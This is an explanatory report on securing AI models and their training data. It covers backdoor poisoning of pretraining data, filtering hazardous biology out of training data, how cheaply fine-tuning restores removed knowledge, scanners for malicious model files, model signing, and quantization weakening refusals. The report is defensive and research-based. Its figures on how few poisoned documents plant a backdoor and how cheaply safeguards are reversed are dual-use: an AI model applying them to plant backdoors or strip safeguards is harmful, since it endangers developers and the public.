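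Researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

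A plausible explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned ones worked. The firm in the running example therefore can't count on good support conversations to cancel out the effect of a few hundred planted ones.

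An attacker might be able to alter far more training data than an attack requires. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others that someone could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. That is well over a thousand times the share that sufficed in the experiment.

Souly and colleagues showed that a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor in pretraining, which makes the model produce gibberish. They did not test whether this backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, or whether more complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging code in particular circumstances, takes more documents, so the results don't show that a few hundred would compromise a finished product. In a separate experiment, they gave a model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, and further training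 on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

### Why spot checks miss them

Suppose a collection of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a reviewer reads a random sample of 100,000. On average the sample contains a quarter of a poisoned document. The chance that it contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 22%

About four times in five, a sample of 100,000 documents contains no poisoned ones for the reviewer to find. Raising the chance of finding one to 95% takes a sample of about 1.2 million, assuming the reviewer recognises a poisoned document on sight. That assumption is realistic for a page of gibberish, but much less so for a fluent article with an odd phrase in it. After finding one, the reviewer still has to find the other 249.

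Running a filter over the whole collection works better. If it catches 90% of the poisoned documents, 25 of the 250 remain, well below the 100 that failed in the experiment. An attacker who expects the filter can plant 2,500 instead, ten times as many, and a filter that catches 99% raises that to a hundred times as many. These rates are hard to guarantee for an attack nobody has seen before, as ModernBERT's results on path traversal showed.

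False alarms matter less here than for most other checks. A filter that wrongly discards 1% of the good documents removes a million of them, but nobody has to review them, and pretraining usually has other text to replace them. The developer can therefore set a much lower threshold for discarding documents than would be tolerable if each flag went to a human reviewer or delayed a customer's answer. Deduplication adds little protection against this attack because each poisoned document contained different random text.

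A filter needs some idea of what a bad document looks like. Esfandiari and colleagues tried to avoid this need with a statistical test of whether somebody has poisoned a previously clean source. They offer a proof that any effective poisoning leaves a detectable trace, and that their test recognises it with a probability better than guessing. On two standard sets of small images, the test's error rates were close to or better than those of the best earlier method. The guarantee is of limited use for web text, because "better than guessing" may be only slightly better, and a developer who scrapes the web has no version known to be clean.

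### Filtering out a subject

Developers also filter pretraining data to keep a model from learning something dangerous, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious. In this case, the unwanted documents are ordinary scientific papers and web pages that nobody planted, and there are a great many of them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such a filter and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the documents that passed it. The filter has two stages. In the first, a program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which the researchers compiled by having a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training set. The rest go to a version of ModernBERT, the small language model from the web-request study, here trained to tell hazardous biology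 from harmless biology and other text. Because ModernBERT reads only these flagged documents, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing that the training took.

The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the main body of pretraining text, they skipped the second stage and discarded the 8.4% of documents that the blocklist flagged. They compared the blocklist with and without the second stage on a smaller portion of more specialised text, which came last in training. The blocklist alone discarded 9.4% of this text. Adding the second stage reduced that to 5.0%, because ModernBERT cleared nearly half of what the blocklist had flagged.

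To measure the effect of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to knowledge useful for weapons. Models can often guess the answers. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and measured the probability the model assigned to each one. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

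For comparison, the researchers applied *circuit breaking* to an unfiltered model. This technique trains small adapters on a finished model to scramble its internal processing when it deals with a chosen subject. It suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did, somewhat better on multiple-choice questions and somewhat worse on the other version. However, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the effect of filtering remained unchanged. A firm that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it for customer support can also weaken the model's refusals without intending to.

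Filtering's weakness is that it affects only what the model has learned. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages by itself. Circuit breaking helped against this attack, and models with both safeguards resisted most attacks better than models with either one alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage.

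Filtering also seems to work better for some faults than others. Other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise facts because they come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or compliant. This hypothesis fits the results so far. Developers should probably not expect removing impolite text to make a chatbot polite.

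### Removing documents or single words

A long article on Syria may contain one paragraph about a disease. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep that paragraph or remove the entire article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of related subjects, such as biology.

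The paper tests two ways of removing a token. In *loss masking*, the medical words stay in the model's input, but the training program doesn't adjust the weights to predict them. The other method also replaces the words with a placeholder, so they never reach the model. It works better but leaves gaps in sentences.

When Rathi and Radford removed tokens, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. The figure was about one thirtieth when they removed whole documents. Both gaps widened as the models grew. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens also harmed ability in biology less than removing documents did, although the models still got slightly worse at biology questions.

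A token filter needs labels for single words, and few datasets have them. Rathi and Radford identified 600 patterns in the internal activity of an existing model, Gemma 2 9B, that respond to medical content. They marked a word as medical if it strongly triggered at least two of these patterns, then extended the mark to neighbouring words that triggered one. Labelling the whole collection this way would have taken too much computation, so they labelled a sample and trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the labels. When they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold made up for a poor classifier, because the filter then removed nearly all the medical text along with some of the rest. A large enough model could still learn the other subjects from what was left, though it performed somewhat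 worse on them.

The choice of method also affects later safety training. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. When medical tokens had been replaced in the training data, models refused medical questions twice as often as models trained on unfiltered data, with no noticeable increase in other refusals. Models trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

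Loss masking changes where the developer has to check. Filtering removes documents from the stored dataset, but masking leaves the words in it and relies on the training program to keep the model from learning them. Someone who runs the program without the mask gets an unfiltered model from a dataset with the correct hash. The developer should therefore include the mask in the hash tree, as Dahme did with the labels.

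### How long the benefit lasts

Anyone who has a model's weights can train the missing knowledge back in. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues measured what this takes for a kind of model that biologists use. A *protein language model* reads proteins as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns to fill in hidden letters. This training also lets it estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. Such models help design medicines but could also help design a dangerous virus, and their developers typically release the weights. The usual safeguard has been to filter viral proteins out of the training data.

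Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the entries, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the entries. They tested how well the models filled in hidden letters, ranked mutations by their effect, and predicted which distant parts of a protein touch. They then fine-tuned filtered models on the removed sequences until the models matched unfiltered ones of the same size.

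The table gives results for the three larger sizes. The second column is the loss in mutation ranking on viral proteins, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with laboratory measurements and 0 means none. This loss comes from the filter that removes all viral proteins, while the cost comes from the broadest filter. The costs for the two smaller models are based on the study's exchange rate for the largest one.

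| Weights | Loss in ranking viral mutations | Computing cost to restore the filling-in of viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | not significant | about $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.068 | about $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 0.124 | $47 to $79 |

Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins more in larger models, because larger models learn more about these proteins from unfiltered data. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models' score for ranking viral mutations rose by 0.196, while the filtered models' score rose by 0.071. The two improved equally on non-viral proteins. The loss varied widely between viral families. Retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had learned best, accounted for about three quarters of the largest model's loss in filling in missing letters in viral sequences. The loss in ranking mutations was close to zero for the influenza family,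 so a developer who removed influenza data because of the average loss would have gained little.

The restored models were nearly as good as unfiltered ones, with a small loss on non-viral proteins. Permitted data also restored part of the ability. When the researchers fine-tuned a filtered model of the largest size only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model in ranking viral mutations. Unrelated Wikipedia text had no such effect in experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, so the subject of the later training probably matters. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and tested one family of models, so their exact figures are uncertain, but the cost would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

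This only appears to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, whose models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology, when most earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred. A *step* is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of text. The 10,000 steps covered only about 305 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the tokens used in pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run takes about ten hours on a single H200, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, and costs around $50. They treat 10,000 steps as the point at which the lost ability had returned, whereas *Deep Ignorance* presents it as the length of attack its models resisted. If the models did resist for that long, $50 is a lower bound on the cost of restoring the ability. *Deep Ignorance* also acknowledges that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can manage several thousand more for very little extra.

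Filtering can be the most durable safeguard tested and still be cheap to reverse, because an attacker can undo the techniques it is compared with for almost nothing. Even a hundred times that amount may be a small sum. Pretraining is expensive mainly because the model has to learn language, or the general structure of proteins, from scratch. A filtered model has already learned this, so the attacker has to teach it only what was filtered out. Filtering's advantage over other techniques is also not always large. For Rathi and Radford's biggest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing *RMU*, a method that disrupts a finished model's knowledge of a subject. Undoing token replacement took 13 times as many.

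The cost grew roughly in proportion to model size between 650 million and 3 billion weights, and it may keep rising for larger models. If that trend continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger than the biggest one in the study would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. Nobody has tested this, and even that sum would deter only some attackers.

Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect good material for a real attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. The estimates of $50 to $80 don't include this cost. Data is hardly an obstacle for protein models, because most viral sequences are in public databases. For other models, the obstacle lasts only until one person has done the work, since that person can publish the dataset or the restored model for everyone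 else.

Filtering is therefore more useful when the developer keeps the weights private, because outsiders can't freely fine-tune the model, and when the removed data is hard to obtain. In one encouraging result from Maiwald and colleagues, removing some virus families from the training data of a model with 650 million weights affected its performance mostly on those families, which suggests that it could not infer the missing families from related ones. So restricting access to the sequences of a few dangerous viruses could limit a model's ability with those viruses, provided that the sequences are not already public.

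## Checks on model files, and proof that a checked file is unchanged

When a firm downloads a finished model, it is too late to filter the training data, but the firm can still check the file for malicious code before loading it and later confirm that it deploys the same file it checked.

### Formats that hold code and formats that hold data

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides model formats into *code-based* ones such as pickle, which store instructions for rebuilding the model, and *data-based* ones such as SafeTensors, which store values in a fixed layout. A loader can't simply ignore pickle instructions that import functions, run them or change existing objects, because harmless models with unusual parts need those instructions.

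New models use pickle less often. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Kellas and colleagues' figure of 44.9% also covered older repositories, so part of the difference comes from what each study counted. Many repositories also keep a pickle copy next to the SafeTensors one for older software. A firm that downloads both should delete the pickle copy, because a program may otherwise load it by default.

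A SafeTensors file gives the loader no function to call, but to run the model, a program also needs to know how many layers it has and what each layer computes. This description usually comes from an installed library, but some repositories supply their own script for it. Malicious code in that script does as much damage as malicious code in a pickle file, so the firm has to check the helper files too. People who fine-tune a model can also add a pickle file to it. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4 and Qwen 3 with an added pickle file that held the training settings.

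Some data-based formats store the whole model, including the description of its layers. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines tools that load complete models and are presented as secure. It reports six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a specially made model run any code the attacker chose. Some were in Keras, a widely used library, and bypassed its "safe mode" option. The paper concludes that a file format cannot guarantee safe loading by itself. A data-based format removes the most direct route for an attack, but the firm still depends on the loader and has to keep it up to date.

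For models that exist only as pickle files, the firm can use a restricted loader. PyTorch, the library developers use to build most models, has one that runs only functions on a short approved list. In Kellas and colleagues' test, this loader stopped every malicious file but refused 95 of the 252 harmless ones, nearly twice as many as PickleBall. People who need a refused model tend to switch the protection off. The makers of flair, a library for analysing text, did this for all their users so that flair's own models would load, and those users now have to rely on a scanner.

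### What a file scanner reads

A scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and checks the names of the functions they would import against a list. ModelScan looks for functions known to be dangerous, Fickling flags everything outside a list of approved functions, and PickleScan combines the two methods.

A function's name is often poor evidence of how a file will use it. Many harmless models in the YOLO family, which recognise objects in images, use `getattr`, a standard Python function that fetches part of an object by name. All three scanners flag those models because attackers can use `getattr` too. Qin and colleagues therefore built a scanner, also called DITTO, that works out how the file would use each function. It simulates loading the file without carrying out the risky operations, picks out the steps that involve them, and has a language model judge whether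 those steps belong to normal loading.

They tested the four scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

| Scanner | Files it could examine | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

The last two columns count only files that the scanner could examine, which makes ModelScan look better than it was. It missed seven malicious files and, judging by the percentages, couldn't examine nine others. It therefore flagged only 76 of the 92 malicious files, or 83%.

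A high detection rate is of little use if a scanner flags safe files just as often. In its default setting, Fickling flags 98.8% of malicious files and 99.5% of safe ones, so a flag barely changes the odds that a file is malicious. A flag multiplies those odds by about 3.5 with PickleScan, 19 with ModelScan and 140 with DITTO. Even with DITTO, if one file in 1,000 is malicious, only about one in eight flagged files is malicious.

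DITTO's figures are promising but probably too favourable, because the same researchers built the tool and assembled the test. The figures also depend on which language model DITTO uses. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when GPT-4.1-nano replaced the default model, but made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. A firm that changes the language model therefore has to measure the error rates again. Kellas and colleagues had earlier found a miss rate of 10.7% and a false-alarm rate of 6.3% for ModelScan. This is only weak confirmation, because Qin and colleagues reused the Kellas collection for part of their test, after finding that one of its 84 "malicious" models was harmless.

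Missing verdicts were a bigger problem in *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested ModelScan on 70 groups of malicious files and 65 groups of harmless ones, where each group held variants of one file. ModelScan was right whenever it reached a verdict, but it reached one for only 67 of the 135 groups. It couldn't complete the scan for 48 of the 70 malicious groups. A check that stops a file only when the scanner prints a warning would have let all 48 through, so the firm should treat an unfinished scan as a failed check.

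ModelAudit, another scanner in the same test, caught all 70 malicious groups but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Rejecting a file if either scanner flagged it gave the same result as using ModelAudit alone, because ModelAudit had already caught every malicious group and adding ModelScan couldn't remove any false alarms. Lan and colleagues made all the files themselves, so these rates are weak evidence of how the scanners would perform on ordinary downloads.

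Hugging Face scans uploaded files with PickleScan, an antivirus program and two commercial scanners. Of 8,859 recent files with a pickle scan result, 2,998 were labelled "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. If a third of files carry warnings, users may well stop reading them. Researchers have also built malicious files that evade widely used scanners, so a clean result lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. The safer policy is to refuse pickle files whenever a SafeTensors version exists, use a restricted loader when it doesn't, and treat the scanner as an additional check.

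### Signing a model step by step

To detect changes made after a scan, the firm needs a record of the file's hash that nobody can alter unnoticed. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a standard for such records, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends this standard and explains its design. Signing and verifying take five steps:

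1. The developer lists every file that belongs to the model, including the weights, the settings and the *tokenizer*, which splits text into tokens.
2. A program computes the hash of each file and writes it into the list, which then serves as the model's *manifest*.
3. The developer signs the manifest.
4. The developer publishes the signed manifest as a separate file next to the model, whose own files stay as they were.
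5. Before loading the model, the recipient decides whether to trust the signer, verifies the signature, computes the hashes of its own copy and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch is enough to reject the model.

One signature covers all the files because they have to work together. If the developer signed each file separately, someone could combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and both signatures would still be valid. The manifest also has a separate hash for each file, so a computer can calculate the hashes in parallel, and a recipient who needs only the SafeTensors weights can verify those without downloading the pickle copy.

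The comparison in step 5 also needs to cover files not on the list. If somebody adds a script to the model's folder, every listed file will still match its hash. CoSAI suggests that model repositories reject such additions, and the firm should do the same.

A developer who signs everything with one secret key must protect it for years, because anyone who steals it can sign a malicious model in the developer's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids the need for a long-lived key by issuing a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate names the person or automated training process that requested it, and that a public log records its use. Recipients can still verify the signature after the certificate expires. The developer can watch the log for models it never meant to release, but will find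 them only after someone has signed them.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows who signed the manifest and that none of the listed files has changed since. CoSAI relies on testing to assess the model's safety and accuracy.

A signature also can't reveal tampering that happened before signing, as in the LiteLLM attack. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, just before publication. A dishonest employee could alter a model after training but before signing, and the signature would cover the altered version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as soon as training ends, and adding another signature at publication to show who approved the release.

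The signer of a model isn't always its developer. For example, NVIDIA illustrates the "signed" badge in its catalogue with the page for Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. Users verify signatures from the catalogue with NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid signature shows that NVIDIA published the files. To know that the files match Meta's release, users have to trust NVIDIA or compare the hashes with Meta's.

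Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions download the model, the signature and the certificate from NVIDIA's servers. An attacker who controlled those servers could replace all three, and the replacement model would pass verification. A firm can reduce this risk by obtaining the certificate once, confirming it through another channel, and using the stored copy from then on.

### Attestations and bills of materials

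An *attestation* is a signed statement about an artifact, tied to its hash, such as "this file passed this scan on this date". CoSAI describes three kinds of attestation, which state a model's hash, the inputs and process used to make the model, or a property such as its score on a test. Each attestation also identifies who made it, and the recipient decides whose attestations to accept.

A signed statement can still be false. The signature only stops the signer from denying the statement later and others from attaching it to a different file. CoSAI expects recipients to stop trusting people who sign false statements, which gives signers a reason to be honest but doesn't help the first firm that relies on a false statement.

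A *bill of materials* for an AI model lists what went into it, typically the datasets, base model, software and settings. Developers already publish some of this in *model cards*, descriptions that they write by hand and that nobody has to check. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) propose that an independent platform run the training and write the list. The user submits data, a model and settings. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the result. In their experiments, producing the list took about 0.4 seconds, whether training had taken 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. These were small models, and hashing takes longer for large ones.

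The main drawback is that users can't run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record. The prototype supports only a few kinds of training, on tables and images, so the firm in the running example couldn't use it to fine-tune its chatbot. Vandendriessche and colleagues also acknowledge that the platform would accept a poisoned dataset in the correct format and record its hash. The platform doesn't yet link one bill of materials to another, so someone tracing a model through several rounds of fine-tuning would have to connect them by hand.

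### Allow, quarantine or block

Attestations have no effect until a checkpoint requires them. Tan and colleagues propose checkpoints that receive each artifact with attestations about its training and release. The training attestations cover the data, code, software versions and settings. The release attestations cover the file's hash and format, any code that comes with it, the results of scans and tests, and the permissions the model needs when it runs, such as network access.

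The checkpoint first checks the file format and refuses unsafe loading methods. It then verifies any signatures and attestations it has received, and scans the files. If the firm has tools that monitor programs as they run, the checkpoint can also use their findings for high-risk artifacts. Finally, it allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and records the reasons.

Tan and colleagues consider a team that downloads a model whose format can run code and whose publisher hasn't signed it. The checks have found no attack, but they provide no good evidence of safety either, so the checkpoint quarantines the model and records what would resolve the problem, such as a signature from the publisher or a copy in a safer format. The team may also load the model on an isolated machine. If the model tries to contact an unknown server, the checkpoint blocks it.

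When evidence such as a signature is missing, the firm can quarantine a model instead of rejecting it or letting it through. But if most developers don't sign their models, most downloads will end up in quarantine, and someone will have to decide on each one. Whether the proposal works in practice depends largely on how many models are quarantined.

Tan and colleagues report no results on this, but they plan to test the checkpoint on compromised software packages, malicious model files and backdoored models. They plan to measure the delay, the false alarms and how often staff make exceptions, as well as coverage, defined as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A checkpoint that quarantined everything would have perfect coverage, so that figure will mean little without the false-alarm rate.

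### A new file needs a new signature

Suppose the firm in the running example can get its model only as a pickle file, signed by the developer. The firm verifies the signature, scans the file and finds nothing wrong. It then converts the model to SafeTensors, fine-tunes it and quantizes it to 4 bits. The developer's signature no longer matches the resulting file, even though every change was legitimate.

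CoSAI holds that whoever changes a model, whether by fine-tuning, quantizing or any other method, has to sign the result. The firm would therefore sign a new manifest for the 4-bit model and attach an attestation with roughly these entries:

| Entry | What the firm records |
|---|---|
| Original model | Its hash, the developer's signature and the date on which the firm verified it |
| Other inputs | The hash of the support conversations |
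| Changes | The programs used for conversion, fine-tuning and quantization, with their versions and settings |
| Checks on the new file | A new file scan and a new behaviour test, with dates and results |
| Signer | The person or automated system responsible |

The record should also include the checks on the original file, but the new file needs its own checks, especially because a compromised conversion program could have added malicious code. A reader can follow the hashes backwards to see who was responsible for each step. CoSAI calls this *signature chaining* and treats it as the second of three maturity levels, after signing single models and before automated rules based on detailed attestations.

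Converting a model from pickle to SafeTensors normally requires loading the pickle file, which would run any malicious code that the scan missed. That code could tamper with the weights before the program writes them to the new file. A later scan would not detect this, because the SafeTensors file would not contain the code. The firm should therefore convert the model on an isolated machine with a restricted loader.

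The firm can check some of these steps directly. Changing only the format leaves every weight the same, so a program can compare the two versions number by number. Quantization changes nearly all the weights, which rules out this comparison, but if the quantization program always produces the same output from the same input, the firm can run it again on another machine and compare hashes. Fine-tuning rarely produces identical weights twice, so the firm has to rely on its records and on testing the result.

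If the firm trains an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged, the developer's signature stays valid for those weights. The firm then signs only the adapter and records the original model's hash. If the firm quantizes the original weights, the developer's signature doesn't cover the quantized version, so the firm has to sign that too.

### Where to verify a signature

The firm can verify a signature when it downloads a model, when it adds the model to its internal registry of approved models, and every time a server loads it.

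| Where the firm verifies | What this catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| At download | A forged or damaged copy | Any later change |
| At registration | A change since signing; missing attestations | A change to the stored file afterwards |
| At every load | A change to the stored file; the wrong version | Any fault that was there when the firm signed |

OpenSSF recommends verifying a model each time someone uses it, including when it becomes the input for another model. CoSAI recommends verifying right after download and ideally again just before loading. The check at loading can't replace the one at download. If a firm fine-tunes a forged model and signs the result, its servers will accept the file at every load because the firm's own signature is valid.

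Registration is the best place to enforce rules about missing evidence, since the firm can check the attestations once for all its servers. Someone with access to the storage can still replace the file afterwards, and only a check at loading would reveal the change. The firm could also leave verification to the model repository, an option that Sigstore offers. But a repository can verify only its own copy, so it cannot detect a change on the firm's machines.

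Verifying a small model every time it loads takes little time. At one gigabyte per second, hashing the firm's 4-bit model takes about four seconds. Hashing a 1,000-gigabyte model would take about 17 minutes, a serious delay when the firm is starting extra servers to handle a rush of customers. CoSAI suggests splitting very large files into portions and hashing them in parallel.

If the loading program hashes the file on disk and then reads it again to load the model, an attacker could replace the file between the two reads, as in the Unix attack on `/tmp/X`. The program can prevent this by reading the file into memory once, hashing that copy and loading the model from it. Making the storage read-only for the servers also helps, and it protects against accidental changes.

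A server that finds a mismatch should refuse to load the model, so a damaged file can interrupt the service. The firm should keep the previous approved version, with its own valid signature, ready to load. Otherwise, whoever is on duty during an outage will be tempted to turn verification off.

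## How later changes to a model undo a safety test

A valid signature doesn't show whether the firm tested the model's behaviour before or after its last change. In the running example, that change is quantization. Other firms delete some of a model's weights, merge it with a second model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools. These changes affect different parts of the system, so they invalidate different test results.

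Most of the evidence is about refusals. Researchers send the same harmful requests to a model before and after a change and compare the share it refuses. If the share falls, the model has become easier to misuse. A rise isn't always an improvement, because the model may also have started refusing harmless requests.

### Quantization

Quantization rounds nearly every weight in a model, and the small errors pass through dozens of layers of calculation. They matter most when two possible next words have almost equal probability. At the start of a reply to a harmful request, those words might be "Sure" and "Sorry", and the rest of the reply usually follows from whichever one the model produces.

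Firms often check only that a quantized model still writes good summaries and answers questions correctly. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether a good result on such a check can justify skipping the safety test. It covers 51 combinations of model and format, drawn from six open-weight models with roughly one to seven billion weights. Some use GGUF, a file format popular on personal computers, at levels from 16 bits per weight down to about two. Eleven use AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that store weights in 4 bits and use sample text to decide how to round them. Six of the combinations, the least compressed versions, serve as baselines for the other 45.

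Each version received 735 quality prompts, such as texts to summarise and programs to write, and 468 safety prompts. The main quality score, BERTScore, measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. Kadadekar calls a version a *hidden danger* if its quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points, or rose, while its refusals fell by at least 10 points. In a *near-hidden* case, quality fell by between 2 and 5 points. Kadadekar found nine hidden dangers and one near-hidden case.

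| Model | Format | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, about 3 bits | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
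| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, about 2 bits | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near-hidden) | GGUF, about 2 bits | −2.12 | −11.36 |

In the first row, the AWQ version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 8.27 points higher on quality than the original, but its refusal rate on harmful requests was 61.82 percentage points lower. The original must therefore have refused at least about 62% of these requests, and the AWQ version at most about 38%. A firm that tested safety only if quality had dropped would have approved this version and might have thought it an improvement. The quality prompts are ordinary tasks, so a model can do well on them however it handles a request for help with a crime.

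Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions are hidden dangers. Two others, both made from Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality as well as safety, so a quality check would have caught them. None of the 22 GGUF versions at about four bits or more is a hidden danger, although Kadadekar rejected one 4-bit version on other grounds.

A firm also can't fix the problem by requiring a higher quality score. Kadadekar compared 36 pairings of quality and safety measures. In every pairing, the two measures rose and fell together for some models and moved in opposite directions for others. Each correlation is based on only a few versions of one model, so the ten cases in the table are stronger evidence than the 36 pairings.

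AI judges graded the answers, and no person checked the grades. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and all ten cases stayed on the list. The smallest losses are still uncertain. By the first judge's count of refusals, no 3-bit version changed by more than 8.18 points, but the table lists a loss of 13.64 points for one of them. The large losses are better supported, since that count changed by as much as 56.82 points for AWQ and 51.36 for GPTQ.

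### A cheap screen for choosing what to test

Kadadekar also proposes a way to decide which quantized versions need a full safety test. A model usually refuses with a stock phrase, such as "I can't help with that", and the versions that lost refusals also tended to lose the phrase. Their remaining refusals began in more varied ways and ran longer. The screen compares four features of a model's refusals before and after quantization:

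- the share that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings, relative to the number of refusals
- how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings
- their average length

It scales each change to a number between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average, giving more weight to the features that tracked lost refusals most closely. A score below 0.10 means low risk, and 0.40 or more means high risk. The GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, for example, scored 0.43, with the share of the most common opening falling by 33.5 points and the average refusal growing by about 68 tokens.

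The screen put 23 of the 45 quantized versions in the low-risk group, and all ten dangerous ones were among the other 22. A firm that followed it would have run about half as many full tests without missing any of the ten.

This result is weaker than it looks. With only ten dangerous versions to find, a screen that catches 72% of them would still find all ten about one time in 27. Kadadekar also tested the screen on the same 45 versions used to set its weights and cutoffs. To partly correct for this, Kadadekar recalculated the weights 45 times, each time leaving out one version and scoring it with weights from the rest. The screen still caught all ten, but the four features and the cutoffs stayed the same. Nobody has shown that the screen works on models larger than about seven billion parameters, and Kadadekar advises recalibrating it before using it elsewhere.

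The screen also saves less work than a firm might expect from the number of skipped tests, because it needs the model's replies to harmful requests. The firm still has to generate those replies, so it saves only the grading and the remaining tests. A firm could reasonably use the screen to decide which versions to test first, but not to approve a version.

### When quantization leaves refusals intact or adds to them

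Other studies found much smaller losses, and some found gains. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 313 forbidden requests. The 4-bit version of Qwen3 8B refused 78.9% of them, compared with 75.4% for the original. The other three models with ordinary safety training also refused slightly more often at 4 bits.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found that quantizing a model to 4 bits can raise or lower its compliance with harmful requests. One test used 400 *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of them and the 4-bit version with 34.8%. The 4-bit version also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. In a second test, Kaya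 supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. Qwen2.5 3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests at 4 bits, compared with 18.0% for the original. A third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no clear change in either test.

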